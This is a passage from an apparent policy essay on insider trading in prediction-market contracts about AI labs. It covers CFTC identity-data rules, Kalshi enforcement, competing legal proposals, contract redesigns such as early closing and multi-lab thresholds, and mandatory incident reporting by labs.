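On 23 November 2026, the CFTC announced a separate rule on trading data. The rule covers certain "fully collateralized" event contracts, for which traders deposit upfront the most they could lose, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026). Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026) reports that exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027. An investigator could then compare the names of traders who bet on a launch with the lab's list of people who knew the date.

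In February 2026 Kalshi announced that it had punished a video editor for betting on contracts about his employer, the YouTube star MrBeast. He was caught because he kept winning bets at long odds. Kalshi took back about $5,400 in profits, fined him $15,000 and suspended him for two years. Someone who expected those penalties and cared only about the money would be deterred if the chance of getting caught was above about 26%. If he also expected to lose his job, a much lower chance would deter him. But a lab engineer who bet on a single launch would not leave the pattern of suspicious wins that exposed the editor.

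Kalshi has traders disclose their employers, which should help with cases like the engineer's. If the exchange knows that a customer works for OpenAI, it can block a bet on an OpenAI launch before anyone loses money. A customer could lie, but the lie would be evidence that the bet was not an innocent mistake. Kalshi will still miss some insiders whose answers are honest. A contractor at a lab may name a staffing agency, an outside tester may name a university, and an engineer's housemate may have an unrelated job.

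Exchanges could check the answers with the labs. The CFTC encourages similar cooperation in sport, where an exchange might report suspicious bets to a league, help with its investigations and consult it about new contracts. A lab could likewise give an exchange the names of everyone on its payroll, rather than only those working on a launch, because the shorter list would itself be a valuable secret. Consulting labs about new contracts is riskier, because a lab has much more at stake in how a contract resolves than a league has in which team wins. A lab might object to a contract on safety failures because the price would be embarrassing. Labs also have no body like a league that could represent them all.

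These rules don't apply to Polymarket's main site, which operates offshore and has the most heavily traded AI contracts. (Polymarket also has a separate, registered US exchange.) Prosecutors can still charge a person who bets on the offshore site, as they did with the Google engineer, but the new rule on identity data won't require that site to collect names. KPMG lists blockchain-based markets as another possible subject for later rules.

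Public criticism can partly substitute for regulation. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a global prediction market that removed a contract on whether a nuclear weapon would be detonated, after nearly $850,000 of trading. In April the company removed another contract, on the rescue of US airmen shot down over Iran, after lawmakers complained. Both contracts were easy to find offensive, but a contract on a chatbot's launch date is unlikely to cause the same outrage, even if more people have inside information about it.

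Congress is focusing on government insiders, with two bills, H.R. 7004 and S. 4188, that target public officials who bet on prediction markets. Neither would stop a lab engineer from betting on a launch. The bills could matter for AI if more government staff test models before release or receive confidential accident reports, but only if the final wording covers bets on what private companies do.

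The day before it approved the December rule, the CFTC also proposed limits on how prediction markets attract customers. Gayed says they would restrict advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers, "risk-free" bonuses and betting with credit cards. Fewer inexperienced people might then lose money to insiders. Prices might become a little less accurate, since their losses help pay for other traders' research, but that is a poor reason to recruit them with misleading bonuses.

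### Three ways to change the law

Macey and Enriques would keep exchanges from listing contracts whose outcomes a few people can control. The business law scholars Turk, Holden and Haugh would rely mainly on punishing misconduct after it happens. Mitts and Ofir would regulate the platforms, the riskiest contracts and people who breach a duty. None of these proposals is specific to AI, so the table shows how each would probably apply to four AI contracts.

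| Contract | Macey and Enriques | Turk, Holden and Haugh | Mitts and Ofir |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-7 by 30 June 2027 | Keep it off exchanges | Allow it, and punish staff who bet on the secret date | Allow it if the platform watches for insiders |
| Any lab's model reaches a certain leaderboard score this year | Allow it if nobody can easily rig the score | Allow it, and punish anyone who rigs the votes | Allow it with ordinary monitoring |
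| A lab confirms by December that someone has stolen its weights | Keep it off exchanges | Allow it, and punish the thieves and any insiders who bet | Prohibit it or restrict it heavily |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 | Keep it off exchanges | Allow it, and punish insiders who breach a duty | Restrict it, and punish insiders who breach a duty |

Of these proposals, only a ban on controllable contracts prevents the harm without having to catch anyone. This matters most for the theft contract, because a fine can't undo the theft of a secret. But the ban would also remove nearly all contracts on single launches, including useful ones such as those on Astra. Control can also change while a contract is open. In January, five labs might be able to reach the leaderboard score by the end of the year. By the last week of December, perhaps only one has a model ready, and whether the contract pays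 may depend on that lab's launch team. An exchange that checked who controlled the outcome only on the contract's opening day would miss this.

Punishing insiders after the event lets honest analysts keep trading, and it works best where a bet leaves evidence of a broken promise. It suits the GPT-7 contract because a lab can usually show who knew the date and what they had agreed to, and the people who lost money to an insider can in principle get it back. It works less well if the insider delayed the launch by raising a safety concern that might have been sincere. OpenAI would be hard to punish if it bet on the AGI contract itself, since a company can't misappropriate its own secret. For stolen weights, the threat of punishment adds little deterrence, because anyone willing to steal them is already risking prison.

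Mitts and Ofir's approach is the most flexible of the three, and it puts part of the burden on platforms, which see the orders and can ask customers who they are. Its weakness for AI contracts is the cost of monitoring. A 2% fee on all trading up to February 2026 in Kalshi's contract on training pauses would have raised about $545, enough for a few hours of an investigator's time. If every contract needed careful monitoring, platforms might drop obscure contracts on safety and keep popular ones on leaderboards. A foundation that wanted a forecast could pay for the monitoring as well as the market maker.

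For these four contracts, a mixture of the proposals seems better than any one of them. The theft contract justifies a ban because its possible harm is much greater than the value of the information in its price. The leaderboard contract needs little more than penalties for cheating and a settlement method that is hard to rig. The GPT-7 contract is the hardest to decide, and redesigning it may be best.

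### Redesigning the contract

Position limits will become more useful once exchanges know who their customers are, because a trader won't be able to avoid them by opening another account in the same name. To deter contractors without discouraging analysts, an exchange could set a limit that starts high and falls as the deadline approaches. Analysts could earn most of their money months ahead, when research is most useful, and then sell some of their contracts as the limit falls. Anyone able to cause a delay in the final week would have less money at stake. Friends could still hold contracts for one another, so the exchange would also need to look for accounts that trade together.

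Closing the market early would do more to limit trading on secret launch dates. Suppose a lab always fixes its launch date two weeks ahead and is equally likely to launch on any day. If a contract covers a launch in a particular month and trading stops when that month begins, staff would already know the dates of 14 out of every 30 launches that fall within such months, or about 47%. If the contract covered a quarter instead, and trading stopped when the quarter began, they would know only 14 out of 91, or about 15%. They would also know when no launch was planned for the first two weeks, but that would help them much less with a three-month contract.

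The public would lose the later updates, which matter to anyone who follows the price closely. Trading on a launch between July and September 2026 would have stopped on 30 June, a month before OpenAI disclosed Astra's name. But a company deciding in June which AI model to build on would still have had the forecast when it needed it.

An exchange can also list a contract that covers several labs at once. Suppose each of five labs has an even chance of releasing a major model this quarter, independently of the others, and a contract pays $1 if at least three do. It should trade at 50 cents. If an employee knows that one lab will release a model, the contract pays as long as at least two of the other four do too. That happens in 11 of the 16 equally likely combinations for those four labs, so the contract is worth about 69 cents. The employee expects to make 19 cents a contract, compared with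 50 cents on a contract about that lab alone.

Each lab's control over the outcome also falls, though less than one might expect. One lab's decision changes the result only if exactly two of the other four launch, which happens in six of the 16 combinations, or 37.5% of the time. With 21 labs and a threshold of 11, one lab's decision would still change the result about 18% of the time. A single lab's influence is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labs, so halving it takes about four times as many labs, which is more than there are at the frontier. The method works better for a contract on the total number of incidents in a year, which can include hundreds of separate events.

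Combining labs in one forecast also removes detail. A customer who wants to know when GPT-7 will arrive learns little from a forecast that three unnamed labs will launch something, though a regulator planning how many people to hire for next year's model tests would find it useful.

Play money removes the financial reward for leaking a secret or causing an accident, which makes it the safest way to forecast a cyberattack or a theft of weights. Metaculus and Manifold can host questions that would be dangerous on a real-money exchange. The usual objection, that people take more care with real money, matters little when hardly anyone is trading. A sponsor could add modest prizes for accuracy over many questions, so that nobody could win much by causing one event. Play money can't prevent every leak, because an employee may still reveal a launch date to look clever.

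### Requiring labs to report incidents

The simplest way to inform the public about past accidents is to require labs to report them. Labs can also explain in a report what happened, which a market price can't show. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives labs 72 hours to report, while California generally allows 15 days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies that sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

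Such laws depend on the lab noticing the incident and admitting that it is serious enough to report. A company that would hide an accident from the public might also describe it to a regulator as a minor fault. Inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and penalties for late reports would make that harder. A market is a poor substitute for these measures, because a contract on an accident usually depends on the lab making the same admission.

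Faster reporting would also leave insiders less time to trade. If a lab waits 15 days to tell the public about a breach, its staff know about it 15 days before other traders do. A three-day limit would cut that by four-fifths. But if the lab reports confidentially to a regulator, the public still doesn't know, and some officials now do. The regulator would need to ban its staff from betting, and should publish at least a short notice as soon as doing so wouldn't help attackers.

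A market could forecast how many incidents there will be next year, which a reporting law can't do. Starting in 2027, California's emergency services office is due to publish annual, anonymized summaries of the incidents reported to it. If the summaries include a total, an exchange could use it to settle a contract on how many incidents labs report. The officials who compile the total would know it first, so the exchange should stop all trading before they begin to count.
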